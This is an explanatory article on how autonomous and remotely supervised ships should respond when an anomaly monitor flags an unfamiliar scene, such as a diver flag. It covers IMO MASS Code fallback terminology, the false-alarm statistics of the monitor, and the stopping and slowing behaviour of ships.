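# Minimal risk conditions for autonomous ships when perception meets an unknown scene

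## What a ship is expected to do when it cannot make sense of a scene

A minimal risk condition is a state, chosen in advance, that keeps risk as low as circumstances allow when an automated vehicle or vessel cannot continue normal operation. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it means that the car has come to a stop. An autonomous or remotely supervised ship can also continue under restrictions, slow down, hold its position, turn away, or hand over to a person ashore, and stopping is often one of its harder options. The choice is most difficult when nothing on board has broken but the ship encounters something its developers did not prepare the software for.

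A small passenger ferry crossing a harbour with nobody at the controls might pick up on its forward camera a buoy with a blue-and-white flag. A mariner would recognise the "alpha" flag, which means that divers are down, probably nearby and out of sight. The ferry's object detector, a neural network that sorts what it finds into a fixed list of classes, has no class for the flag. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) uses ten real scenes with diver flags, taken from the camera of milliAmpère, a research vessel that operates in a sheltered harbour. It adds ten scenes each of a person overboard, a fire and an improvised warning sign, with the fires and signs added to real frames by an image generator. In such scenes a ship can measure every distance correctly and still do the wrong thing, because the right action depends on what the objects mean.

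### What the sensors pick up and what they miss

A ship that navigates by itself usually draws on four sources of information. Radar detects objects at long range, even in darkness and fog. Lidar measures the shapes of nearby objects accurately by timing reflected laser pulses. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) provides the identity, position and course that other ships broadcast by radio. Cameras show colour, lettering, smoke and gestures such as a raised arm, which the other three cannot. Software merges the data into tracks of moving objects. A collision-avoidance program then simulates a set of course and speed changes and scores each one for collision risk, manoeuvring effort and breaches of COLREG, the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea.

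No component in this chain fails when the ferry meets a buoy flying a diver flag. The buoy probably has no AIS transmitter. Radar or lidar may detect a small floating object. The camera software that separates water from everything else marks the buoy as an obstacle and the surface around it as free. The planner therefore routes the ferry past the buoy at its usual clearance, which may well take it over the divers.

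An anomaly monitor adds a check on the perception system itself. Christensen and colleagues adapted one that works on embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar images close together. The monitor scores how far the current scene lies from the vessel's earlier experience and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers call a scene far from that experience out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to train and test the system. The alarm only marks the scene as unusual. It does not identify the flag or establish that anyone is in danger. Monitors also raise false alarms and miss real anomalies.

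### How an unknown scene differs from a breakdown

Engineers can list most breakdowns beforehand. Christensen and colleagues count sensor loss and jammed satellite positioning among these foreseeable technical failures, and separate them from situations that have traditionally needed human judgement because they are ambiguous, varied or rare in the data. An engine failure shows up on a gauge and limits what the ship can do, but it leaves the picture of the surroundings intact. A lost radio link is also easy to detect, and the ship can still steer by its own sensors. When a ship in working order meets an unknown scene, every action is still physically possible, but it is unclear which are safe.

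That doubt also affects the emergency response. To turn away or stop somewhere safe, the ship has to know where the safe water is, and part of that knowledge comes from the camera system that has just triggered the alarm. Automated cars face the same problem. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) describes a car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the driving software cannot reliably bring it to a proper stop because the car is already outside the conditions the software was designed for. The paper proposes letting a vehicle operate only where it can still carry out an adequate emergency manoeuvre, if necessary with a separate system dedicated to that manoeuvre.

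A ship is somewhat better off than that car because radar, lidar and AIS still give it the geometry of the scene. An alarm about the camera image is no evidence that these other sensors are wrong. They can keep the ferry from hitting the buoy, but not from hitting the divers.

### From the road to the sea

The usual definition of a minimal risk condition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It is a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. (This wording is from the April 2021 edition; SAE International (2026) has since issued a new one.) The definition leaves open whether the vehicle stops in its own lane, leaves the active lanes first, or returns to a depot. Connected Automated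 Driving's *minimal risk condition*, an entry in an online taxonomy, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar may do best to stop immediately.

J3016 also describes a road case much like the diver flag. An automated car detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Stopping and asking for help works here because a stopped car stays where it is and the bag does not become more dangerous during the wait.

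Even on the road, Brettin and colleagues point out, the manoeuvre that brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition can itself be unsafe. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following vehicle's reaction time, and concluded that, on their assumptions, straight-line braking could count as unsafe in that situation. The car ends up stable and stopped, but it may have caused a rear-end collision on the way. In their view, a manoeuvre counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the vehicle takes account of its surroundings when choosing it. In an unknown scene, the vehicle may not be able to do that.

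The end state also carries risk. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk in the current situation, which need not be a safe state. For example, a car stopped in a live motorway lane may have reached the lowest-risk state available and still be in serious danger.

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) applies the vocabulary of automated road vehicles to ships. It uses the term "minimum risk condition" because a fully safe condition may be impossible to define. Its example is a ship at sea with its engine stopped. Unlike a car, a ship has no brakes to hold it in place. It slows through the drag of the water and by reversing its propeller, and stopping can take many times its own length. Once stopped, it drifts with the wind and current, and it cannot steer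 without water flowing past the rudder. Christensen and colleagues therefore reject the assumption, common in robotics, that a machine can stop and wait for help when it is uncertain. They write that stopping is not always possible for a vessel and can even increase the risk.

### Two ships with different options

How much of the road idea survives depends on the vessel, and two illustrative ships mark out the range.

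The cargo ship is 120 metres long and carries goods along the coast between neighbouring countries. It travels at 12 knots (about 6.2 metres per second), so it covers its own length about every 19 seconds. It has one propeller, one rudder and an anchor, but no station-keeping (the automatic use of thrusters to hold a fixed position), so it drifts if it stops without anchoring.

The harbour ferry is the vessel from the opening example, a small passenger boat that crosses sheltered water at a few knots. Its thrusters can push in any direction, so it can stop and hold its position in moderate wind and current. Both ships have cameras, radar, AIS and an anomaly monitor, and the ferry also has lidar. People in a remote operations centre (ROC) watch over both ships and can take control of them. The engines, steering and radio link all work.

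For the ferry, "stop and hold" is close to what a road engineer means by a minimal risk condition. Christensen and colleagues made station-keeping their system's default whenever the software returned no usable answer or found no safe path. The diver flag case shows a weakness in that default, because a vessel holds position by turning its propellers, which it should not do directly above divers. The cargo ship does not have this option. Its nearest equivalents are moving slowly, drifting and anchoring, each of which depends on having suitable space, weather or water depth.

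Timing separates ships from cars as well. Rødseth and colleagues expect ships to rely on human help for longer than cars will, partly because most merchant ships move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives a person time to step in. They describe the arrangement with two quantities. The response deadline, $T_{\mathrm{DL}}$, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the operation safe by itself. The maximum response time, $T_{\mathrm{MR}}$, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. An operator may safely be away from the controls only while

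$$T_{\mathrm{DL}} > T_{\mathrm{MR}}.$$

In one example, the automation requests an operator when traffic becomes too dense and keeps steering while it waits. If the operator does not take control before a deadline, the ship enters its minimum risk condition, which could be to stop and hold position until the operator does.

The scheme assumes that the automation can calculate its own deadline. In dense traffic it probably can, because the other ships have positions and speeds. With the diver flag, the time until the ferry reaches the buoy is easy to compute, but it does not give a reliable deadline because the divers may be closer to the ferry than their flag is. This uncertainty about the deadline in an unknown scene is a reason to begin some cautious action at the alarm instead of waiting for the deadline.

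### The vocabulary of the MASS Code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, settled its own terms in May 2026 in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Two of them describe limits. The operational design domain (ODD) is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended", and it applies to one system or function, such as camera perception. The operational envelope (OE) sets out the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship, and it should cover every reasonably foreseeable degraded state in which the ship can still operate safely.

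The remaining terms describe what happens as a ship approaches and passes those limits. In the table, the cargo ship is on its way to port when it meets an unfamiliar floating object.

| Term | Meaning in the MASS Code | The cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Operation within the OE | It sails in open coastal water at 12 knots and its systems recognise what is around it. |
| Degraded state | A deviation from normal operation or condition that could lead to a fallback state | The anomaly monitor raises an alarm. Camera perception is outside its ODD, but the OE allows the ship to continue here on radar and AIS at reduced speed. |
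| Fallback state | A predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its OE | A narrow fairway lies ahead, and the OE requires reliable camera perception there. The ship turns onto a slow waiting track in open water and alerts the ROC. |
| Unsafe state | Operation outside the OE but not in a fallback state, or beyond the ship's capabilities, with the potential to cause an accident directly | The alarm comes when the ship is already in the fairway, with no room for the waiting track. |
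| Contingency plan | The plan for a deviation that goes beyond a predefined fallback state | The ROC warns nearby traffic and prepares the ship to anchor. |

The last two rows also show a poor design. IMO allows a ship several fallback states, and a sensible designer would add one for the fairway, perhaps continuing at the lowest speed at which the rudder still works. The definition of a fallback state does not require the ship to be stationary, and in this respect IMO's term suits ships better than the similar road term. The Code uses "fallback response" for the actions that take a ship into a fallback state, keep it safe there and bring it out again.

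A degraded state lies inside the envelope. When a single system leaves its ODD, the ship as a whole has not necessarily left its OE, and as long as it remains within the OE it is still, formally, in normal operation. An anomaly alarm alone therefore does not oblige the ship to fall back. The answer turns on what the designers wrote into the envelope about sailing without trustworthy camera perception, in which waters and at what speed. (Chapter 9 of the Code blurs the line by attaching the words "fallback state" to operation at a reduced performance level, which chapter 8 would in many cases class as degraded.)

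It is less obvious that an unfamiliar scene counts as leaving the ODD. The Code's examples of ODD limits include geographical boundaries, maximum wind speed and wave height. The ferry at the diver flag is within every limit of that sort because it is in the right harbour on a calm, clear day. Christensen and colleagues explain that a learned model's competence is implicit in its training data, so nobody can list its limits. IMO nevertheless expects a system to be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD, and an anomaly monitor is one way to do this for scenes that no designer thought to list.

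IMO's definition of situational awareness supports this reading. It covers perception of the surroundings, "the comprehension of their meaning", and projection of what will happen next. Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should maintain adequate awareness in this sense. The ferry has perceived the flag but not understood what it means, so it wrongly projects a clear path past a buoy.

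### Which ships the Code covers, and from when

The MASS Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which broadly means cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It applies when the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) considers compliance with the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for the ship's autonomous or remote functions. The Code does not cover high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships in non-commercial service. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage.

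The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It is not mandatory, and its provisions are worded as what ships and operators "should" do. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments can now try it while IMO prepares a binding version. Under IMO's May 2026 timetable, its Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to plan an "experience-building phase". Development of the mandatory code would follow in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

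This scope includes the cargo ship but excludes the ferry because it carries passengers. The national maritime authority is responsible for approving the ferry. Norway's authority published guidelines for such approvals in 2020. According to Rødseth and colleagues, the guidelines require an operator to describe the ship's functions, its operating area and conditions, and how responsibility is divided between people and automation. The operator must update the description if the operating area changes.

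## Judging the alarm: carry on, operate with limits or fall back

When an anomaly monitor raises an alarm, the ship can carry on, continue under limits such as a lower speed, or enter a fallback state. IMO's MASS Code allows all three, because a system can leave its ODD without the ship leaving its OE. The alarm is evidence about one system, so the ship's response should depend on how good that evidence is, what the other sensors show and how much room the ship has left.

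Designers have to settle most of this before the ship sails. The record that accompanies a ship's safety certificate has a table for the "conditions of entry" to each fallback state, and under the Code these conditions should be predefined and testable. "The scene looks strange" is too vague to test, so a condition needs to be more specific, such as "three warnings within five seconds and an unclassified radar contact within 300 metres of the track". Whether that condition is sensible depends on how often the monitor is wrong.

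### How the monitor scores a scene

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues developed the monitor for drones and other fast robots in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). Christensen and colleagues adapted it to harbour images. The monitor handles each camera image in four steps.

1. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, writes one sentence about the image. Its instructions are to describe objects and hazards that matter for navigation and to leave out the ship itself and anyone on board.
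2. A second model converts the sentence into an embedding.
3. The software compares this embedding with those of 1,000 ordinary images, prepared in the same way beforehand. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Only the largest of the 1,000 similarities counts, so in effect the software looks up the most similar scene in its stored experience.
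4. If that largest similarity is below 0.7625, the monitor marks the image as anomalous.

As a formula, the anomaly score of an image with embedding $e$, compared with the stored embeddings $e_i$, is

$$s = 1 - \max_i \cos(e, e_i),$$

and the monitor issues a warning when $s$ exceeds 0.2375. (A "warning" here is the result for one image, and an "alarm" is the state on which the ship acts.)

To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues scored each of the 1,000 ordinary images against the other 999 and took the 95% quantile, the value that 95 per cent of the scores do not exceed. The threshold is therefore expected to produce a false warning for about one ordinary image in twenty. On 100 new ordinary images, the monitor gave false warnings for about 4 per cent. It also caught all ten anomalies that the researchers had made by editing images, including a dock on fire, ice sheets and floating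 containers.

The score applies to the whole sentence, so it does not show where the strange object is or how far away it is. Details missing from the sentence also cannot raise the score. If the caption for the ferry's diver-flag scene reads "a small buoy ahead in calm water", the comparison does not include the flag. Sinha and colleagues built a similar difficulty into their written test scenes for an air taxi, where a swarming flock of birds was an anomaly but a flying bird was not. They rated these scenes harder than those for a warehouse robot, where the anomaly might be a smoking battery on a conveyor belt.

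### What the test results can support

Ten catches out of ten is a perfect score on a very small test. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, has a simple lower limit when every trial succeeds:

$$\frac{n}{n + z^2} = \frac{10}{10 + 1.96^2} \approx 0.72.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the result means the monitor could still miss more than a quarter of such anomalies. Raising the lower limit on its detection rate to 0.95 would take 73 catches without a miss. That calculation assumes that the test anomalies are a fair sample of what the ship will meet, which is hard to claim for hazards that researchers thought up and edited into pictures. Christensen and colleagues describe the evidence as small and the hazards as synthetic.

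The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since four false warnings in 100 images give a Wilson interval of about 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. The test images came from the same dataset as the 1,000 stored ones, so the rate applies to familiar scenes. In another harbour, or in the same harbour in winter, ordinary scenes could trigger false warnings more often.

Robotics research shows that an alarm's false-alarm rate can differ widely from the rate its threshold was set to give. *EgoOddball* (2026) includes a test in which the alarm was simply a timer that went off when a robot's sorting task ran longer than 95 per cent of the successful calibration runs. That threshold should give about 5 per cent false alarms, but the timer produced 16.1 per cent. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons why calibrated rates fail to carry over to real use, including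 changing surroundings, worn hardware and sensor drift, all of which can affect a ship's camera.

Sinha and colleagues found that the variety of ordinary things in the stored experience mattered more than the number of observations. For the ferry, a few hundred reference images of fog, regattas, snow and low sun might help more than thousands from calm summer afternoons.

### What 4 per cent means in an hour

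The adapted monitor processes one image every one or two seconds, mainly because it sends each image to a vision-language model in the cloud. If 4 per cent of the resulting 1,800 to 3,600 images an hour triggered false warnings, the ship would get 72 to 144 false warnings an hour. At one image a second, the cargo ship travelling at 12 knots would receive a false warning about every 25 seconds, or every 150 metres.

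The monitor would also give false warnings on a short ferry crossing. In a three-week public trial in Trondheim, the ferry milliAmpere2 made almost 500 trips over a 100-metre crossing (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry*). At 2 knots, the normal speed of its smaller predecessor, each crossing would take a little over a minute and a half. The monitor would give two to four false warnings per trip, and perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 over the trial.

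At that rate, a ship under way for 5,000 hours a year would collect up to 720,000 false warnings, and no ship could enter a fallback state that often. In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) propose that events expected more than once a year should not force a ship into a minimum risk condition. The ship should be able to continue normally or deal with the situation in some other way. Their example is equipment failure, but the same rule seems to fit false alarms that are known to recur.

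The Code also supports this approach. It says an alert should go out when a critical system exceeds its ODD or is about to, but also that the alert system should keep the number of alerts down and, if practicable, give no more than one for each situation. If every warning counted as a departure from the ODD, a system could not meet both provisions, and operators would soon stop reading the alerts. It makes more sense to treat a warning as a reason to check, and to send the ODD alert only after some further test confirms the alarm.

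### Waiting for the warning to persist

The simplest further test is repetition. If the ship acts only after three warnings in a row, and if errors in successive images are independent, the false-alarm rate at one image a second falls to

$$3{,}600 \times 0.04^3 \approx 0.23 \text{ an hour},$$

or one in a little over four hours. That would still come to more than 1,000 a year for the ship above. On the same assumption, six in a row would be enough to get below one a year.

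The assumption is wrong, however, because a low sun ahead of the ferry produces the same glitter and much the same caption and score in every image until the ferry turns. The 144 false warnings could arrive in one unbroken stretch of nearly two and a half minutes instead of being scattered through the hour, and the three-in-a-row rule would then only delay the false alarm. Even with a moderate link between images, where half of all false warnings were followed immediately by another, the rule would leave about 18 false alarms an hour.

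Evidence from boats suggests that errors in successive frames are strongly correlated. In *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, Žust and Kristan (2022) tried to improve a network that separates water from obstacles but often mistakes reflections and sun glitter for solid objects. Averaging the network's internal features over six successive frames cut false detections by only 29 per cent, and a version that learned how reflections ripple over time cut them by about 40 per cent. Both reductions are far smaller than independent errors would allow. Reflections on completely still water remained a problem because they hardly change from frame to frame. However, the task differs from anomaly monitoring, and the frames came about ten times a second, so images a full second apart may be less alike.

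Repetition also doesn't help detect a constant error. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), checking an object's history for consistency could not detect a constant error in its position, but checking against sensor data could if the error was large enough.

The rule also reduces detections. Suppose the monitor catches a real anomaly in 72 per cent of images, the lower limit from the small test. Then, again assuming independence, the chance of three catches in the first three images is under 40 per cent. Requiring only two warnings in any three images would raise the chance to about 81 per cent, but with up to 17 false alarms an hour. Three images take three to six seconds, in which the cargo ship covers 19 to 37 metres and the ferry, at 2 knots, covers 3 to 6. This delay matters little for a fire seen across the harbour, but a lot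 for a flag that the camera can make out only when the ferry is almost upon it.

A sounder approach is to calibrate on whole trips. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this for robots because successive observations within one run are not independent. In the simplest version, engineers record the highest anomaly score from each ordinary run and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of new runs will exceed it at any point. For the ferry, a 5 per cent limit per crossing would mean about 25 false alarms in 500 crossings, compared with the 1,000 or more warnings above. With 499 recorded crossings, the strictest limit the method could guarantee would be one false alarm in 500. However, the crossings would have to resemble one another, and a threshold this high would miss more real anomalies. The method suits the cargo ship less well because its voyages are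 long, varied and fewer in number.

Designers can also choose the acceptable miss rate first. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets its warning threshold from examples of states that a person judged unsafe, and acknowledges that a lower miss rate can bring more false alarms. With ten examples, a method of this kind cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 9 per cent. The guarantee also requires future hazards to resemble the examples, which nobody can promise for an unknown scene.

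### What the other sensors can confirm

Checking an alarm with a different sensor gives more independent evidence than repeating the check with the same camera, and it can work very well for false alarms from sun glitter. *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation* (2018) used a stereo camera pair to verify detections on an unmanned boat. The check removed false detections caused by glitter and improved the F-score, a combined measure of false and missed detections, by about 77 per cent in those scenes.

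Requiring two signals to agree can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss some failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combined a monitor of what a robot observed with a monitor of how it acted. When both signals had to agree, the system predicted 91 per cent of failures. A more permissive variant predicted every failure but gave false alarms very often, far more than the system that required agreement.

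Whether that rule suits a ship depends on what each sensor can detect. If the camera warning concerns a floating container, a lidar return in the same direction is good confirmation, and a clear lidar scan at close range is some reason to doubt the warning. With the diver flag, lidar can confirm the buoy but cannot detect the divers. An empty radar picture does not rule out a swimmer, because a swimmer's head gives a very weak echo. Agreement between sensors can strengthen an alarm, but a second sensor that detects nothing should cancel one only if it could have detected the suspected hazard.

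The sensors can also help show whether one camera or the whole view of the scene is in doubt. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) covers both detecting faults and identifying which part of a perception system has failed, using a graph that links diagnostic information. Its tests used a self-driving system in simulation. On a boat, some causes are easy to recognise. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* (2015) describes a boat heading straight towards a low sun, where a large patch of glare is detected as an obstacle. It suggests using the compass, motion sensors and a model of the sun's position to identify such a patch.

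Even if glare explains the alarm, the water may still be unsafe because the camera cannot see through the glare. If radar and lidar are working normally, the ship may be able to continue with limits, treating that sector as having no camera coverage. If radar is also cluttered and AIS positions do not match what the sensors detect, the whole picture is in doubt and the case for falling back is much stronger.

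### Position, track and room

An odd object two kilometres off to one side calls for a less urgent response than the same object dead ahead. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) make this distinction for automated cars in *The missing link*, noting that an error close to the vehicle may be hazardous while the same error far away is harmless. They define dangerous errors as patterns over time in a particular driving situation, such as missing objects within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also supports looking at errors over time. In its simulations, a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps in detection were short enough.

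The embedding monitor doesn't give the unknown object's position, so the ship has to find it another way. It could look for a radar or lidar contact in the camera's field of view that has no AIS signal and no recognised class, or it could use a slower vision-language model to locate the object. If neither method locates it, the cautious assumption is that the object lies on the ship's track.

The ship can then calculate how long it may wait. Let $d$ be the distance to the suspected hazard, $v$ the ship's speed, $t_c$ the time needed for confirmation and $d_f$ the distance that the chosen fallback response needs, with a safety margin. Waiting is acceptable only while

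$$d > v\,t_c + d_f.$$

If confirmation takes 19 seconds, the cargo ship travels almost its own length before it starts to respond. When the inequality fails, the ship has to act on the evidence it has. When the distance is unknown, as with divers somewhere around their flag, $d$ should be measured to the edge of the area they might occupy rather than to the flag.

### A cheap step first

A ship can go straight to the full fallback response at every warning. This is simple to test and loses no time when the hazard is real, but false alarms would trigger it often. If a truly dangerous unknown scene occurs once in 100 hours of sailing, 144 false warnings an hour would mean 14,400 for each dangerous scene. Requiring three warnings in a row would reduce that to 23 false alarms if errors were independent, or about 1,800 if half of all false warnings were followed by another. Each unnecessary manoeuvre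 carries its own risk, and under the Code, action to avoid a collision should not create another situation with intolerable risk.

The alternative is to take more disruptive steps only as the evidence gets stronger. A step is worth taking when the probability of a real hazard, multiplied by the harm the step would prevent, outweighs the disruption it causes. After a single warning that probability is tiny, so the response should cause almost no disruption.

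| Evidence | Response | Likely status under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| One warning, with nothing unexplained near the track | Check the next images and the other sensors, and log the result | Normal operation |
| Repeated warnings, or one warning together with an unexplained object near the track | Send one alert to the ROC, reduce speed if traffic allows and keep escape routes open | Degraded state, if the OE permits continued operation |
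| A hazard that the ship cannot handle within its OE, or no room left to wait | Begin the fallback response planned for those waters | Fallback state |

A ship does not have to go through every row. If an unexplained object is just ahead when the first warning comes, the ship should go straight to the last row.

Sinha and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their fast monitor triggers a slower language model, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous, since many are not. Meanwhile, the planner considers several recovery routes and allows only movements that keep all of them available until the slower model is due to answer. The robot usually slows down during this time. It then resumes its task or commits to one of the routes.

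In 500 simulated drone scenarios, this method reached the chosen recovery area every time. A planner that kept a fallback route but ignored the decision delay succeeded in 23 per cent, and one that began planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15 per cent. The result makes a good case for planning around the delay, but the method depends on knowing the longest possible delay. The simulation assumed at most 1.5 seconds, whereas step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average in the hardware tests. A ship must also allow for wind and current, which can close off an escape route while it waits for a decision.

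The slower model also makes mistakes. In the written air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If those rates carried over to the ship, 144 false warnings an hour would fall to about 14, but the model would miss roughly one real danger in nine. Newer models would probably do better, but a "harmless" classification should not cancel the precautions when an unexplained object remains on the track.

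The graded approach is clearly better for the cargo ship, because its full responses are slow and hard to undo. The ferry can stop within a short distance and start again, so it can move to a full response sooner. However, holding position above a possible diver carries its own risk.

### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

Similarity scores fluctuate. If the largest similarity alternates between 0.76 and 0.77 from one image to the next, a single threshold of 0.7625 switches the alert on and off every second. In the design by Christensen and colleagues, the cautious manoeuvre continues until an operator takes over or the alert clears, so a flickering alert could start and end the manoeuvre repeatedly.

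The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for leaving a state than for entering it. The ship might enter the alarm state after repeated similarities below 0.7625 and leave it only after ten consecutive images above 0.80. These exit values are illustrative, and engineers would have to tune them on recorded voyages. With hysteresis, the alarm stays on through brief improvements in the score and the ROC receives one alert instead of dozens, but false alarms last longer.

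The score may also return to normal while the danger remains. As the ferry passes the buoy, the flag leaves the forward camera's view and the image looks ordinary again, just when the ferry may be closest to the divers. The software should record where the warning arose and keep the alarm on until the ferry is clear of that area, whatever the full criteria for ending a fallback are.

### When the monitor stays silent

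All these rules apply only after a warning. Øie and colleagues consider a missing warning a major concern, because a system that does not register its failure to detect an object will not call the operator, who may be monitoring several ships at once. Christensen and colleagues likewise state that their manoeuvre selector, which chooses a short cautious movement after an alert, does not guarantee that the alert will come. Without an alert, the ship's ordinary navigation software stays in control and treats the scene as normal.

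Øie and colleagues recommend several types of object detection that work independently. This would help if the camera misses a container, but much less with the diver flag. If the caption leaves out the flag, the divers' safety depends on precautions that don't need an alarm, such as a route away from known diving sites and a low speed limit wherever people are likely to be in the water.

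## Slowing down, stopping and holding position

Slowing down is the mildest response to an alarm, but most vessels lose their steering if they slow to a stop. They may also keep moving, because a ship that has stopped relative to the water still drifts over the seabed with the current. To stay in place over the seabed, it needs an anchor, or thrusters that push against the wind and current.

### Reducing thrust

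When the propeller gives less thrust, the drag of the water slows the ship. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so a ship loses speed quickly at first and then more and more gradually. IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) use this relationship in a simple model of stopping. With no thrust at all, it gives the distance $x$ in which a ship of length $L$ slows from $v_0$ to $v$:

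$$x = 2AL\,\ln\frac{v_0}{v}.$$

The coefficient $A$ depends on the ship's mass and hull drag, and IMO gives typical values of 5 to 8 for cargo ships. The 120-metre cargo ship would therefore cover about 830 to 1,330 metres while slowing from 12 knots to 6, in roughly three to five minutes. Slowing from 6 knots to 3 would take the same distance and twice the time.

A ship that cuts its thrust completely can lose control long before it stops, because much of the flow past the rudder comes from the propeller. Yabuki and Yoshimura (2010), in *On the Control of CPP Ships by Steering During In-Harbour Ship-Handling*, tested a 105-metre training ship with one rudder and one controllable-pitch propeller, whose blades swivel to change the thrust. At zero pitch, the coasting ship turned into a wind of only 1 metre per second despite full rudder. It held its course in a wind of 5 to 6 metres per second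 when the propeller was set to the smallest ahead pitch that still gave adequate steering.

For an autonomous ship, "slow down" should mean the lowest thrust at which that ship still responds to its rudder. The setting depends on the weather, because wind affects control more when its speed is high compared with the ship's. A wind of 10 metres per second is 1.6 times as fast as a ship moving at 12 knots, and nearly five times as fast once the ship slows to 4 knots.

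### The crash stop

A crash stop slows the ship by reversing the propeller's thrust. With a fixed-pitch propeller, the shaft has to stop and turn the other way, while a controllable-pitch propeller only has to swivel its blades. Either way, astern thrust takes time to build up (60 seconds in IMO's illustrative figures). In the standard test, the crew orders full astern from a steady speed, keeps the rudder amidships and waits until the ship is dead in the water. The stopping distance depends mainly on the ship's astern power relative to its displacement (its weight).

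A late crash stop is almost useless because thrust takes time to build up. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, describes a collision in which the master of the *APL Guam* ordered full astern while the ship was moving at 6 knots, about 41 seconds before it hit the *Marcliff*. A ship slowing from that speed covers at most 127 metres in 41 seconds, and its propeller may not yet have reached full astern thrust.

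A ship can also swing while its propeller runs astern. Yabuki and Yoshimura compared two ways of reversing on the same ship, which could reverse either its propeller pitch (controllable-pitch mode) or its engine (fixed-pitch mode). In fixed-pitch mode the bow swung steadily to starboard, and the rudder could control the direction well enough. In controllable-pitch mode the direction seemed to depend mainly on the wind direction when the reversal began, and steering had no visible effect on it.

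Yabuki and Yoshimura propose putting the rudder hard over before reversing, so that the ship starts to swing in the chosen direction. In simulated crash stops from 6 knots, this delayed the astern thrust by 15 seconds, but the ship still stopped within 2.5 ship lengths, the same forward distance as with the rudder amidships, because the turn added enough drag to make up for the delay. It also took the ship well to one side of its original track, whereas the ordinary crash stop left it almost on that track. The method looks attractive for an unknown object dead ahead, provided the water to starboard is known to be safe. They leave open whether it works on ships with a different layout.

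Very large ships are even harder to stop predictably. *The Stopping Behaviour of Large Tankers* (Brende, 1977) reported sea trials of tankers of 250,000 and 390,000 deadweight tonnes. Weather and chance conditions at the start affected the crash stops so strongly that one trial was a poor guide to the next. The ships could end up as far to one side as the width of a turning circle, in a position nobody could predict. A hard turn needed much less room ahead and went in a known direction, so Brende preferred to turn first and stop the engine only once the ship was circling. The cargo ship is far smaller and has more stopping power for its weight, so its stops should vary less, but a turn is probably still more predictable.

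An autonomous ship's planner relies on simulated manoeuvres. *Development of a Mathematical Model for Harbor-Maneuvers to Realize Modeling Automation* (2023) compared predicted motion with tests of a free-running ship model. The error measure was two to three times larger for crash-astern runs, in which the propeller is reversed to stop the ship, than for the random manoeuvres in the main test. The error of a conventional mathematical model grew by a similar amount. A planner should therefore leave a wider margin around a predicted stop than around other predicted manoeuvres, especially to the sides.

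### Official limits and typical performance

IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability*, adopted as resolution MSC.137(76), apply to ships at least 100 metres long and to chemical tankers and gas carriers of any length, but not to high-speed craft. The resolution invites governments to encourage use of the standards for ships built from 2004 onwards, so it is not binding by itself. The cargo ship is long enough for the standards to apply, but the ferry is too short.

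Two of the limits matter most here:

- **Track reach** is the distance along the ship's path from the full-astern order to the point where the ship stops in the water. It should not exceed 15 ship lengths, although a national authority may allow up to 20 for ships of large displacement.
- **Advance** is the distance a ship travels in its original direction, with the rudder hard over, before its heading has changed by 90 degrees. It should not exceed 4.5 ship lengths.

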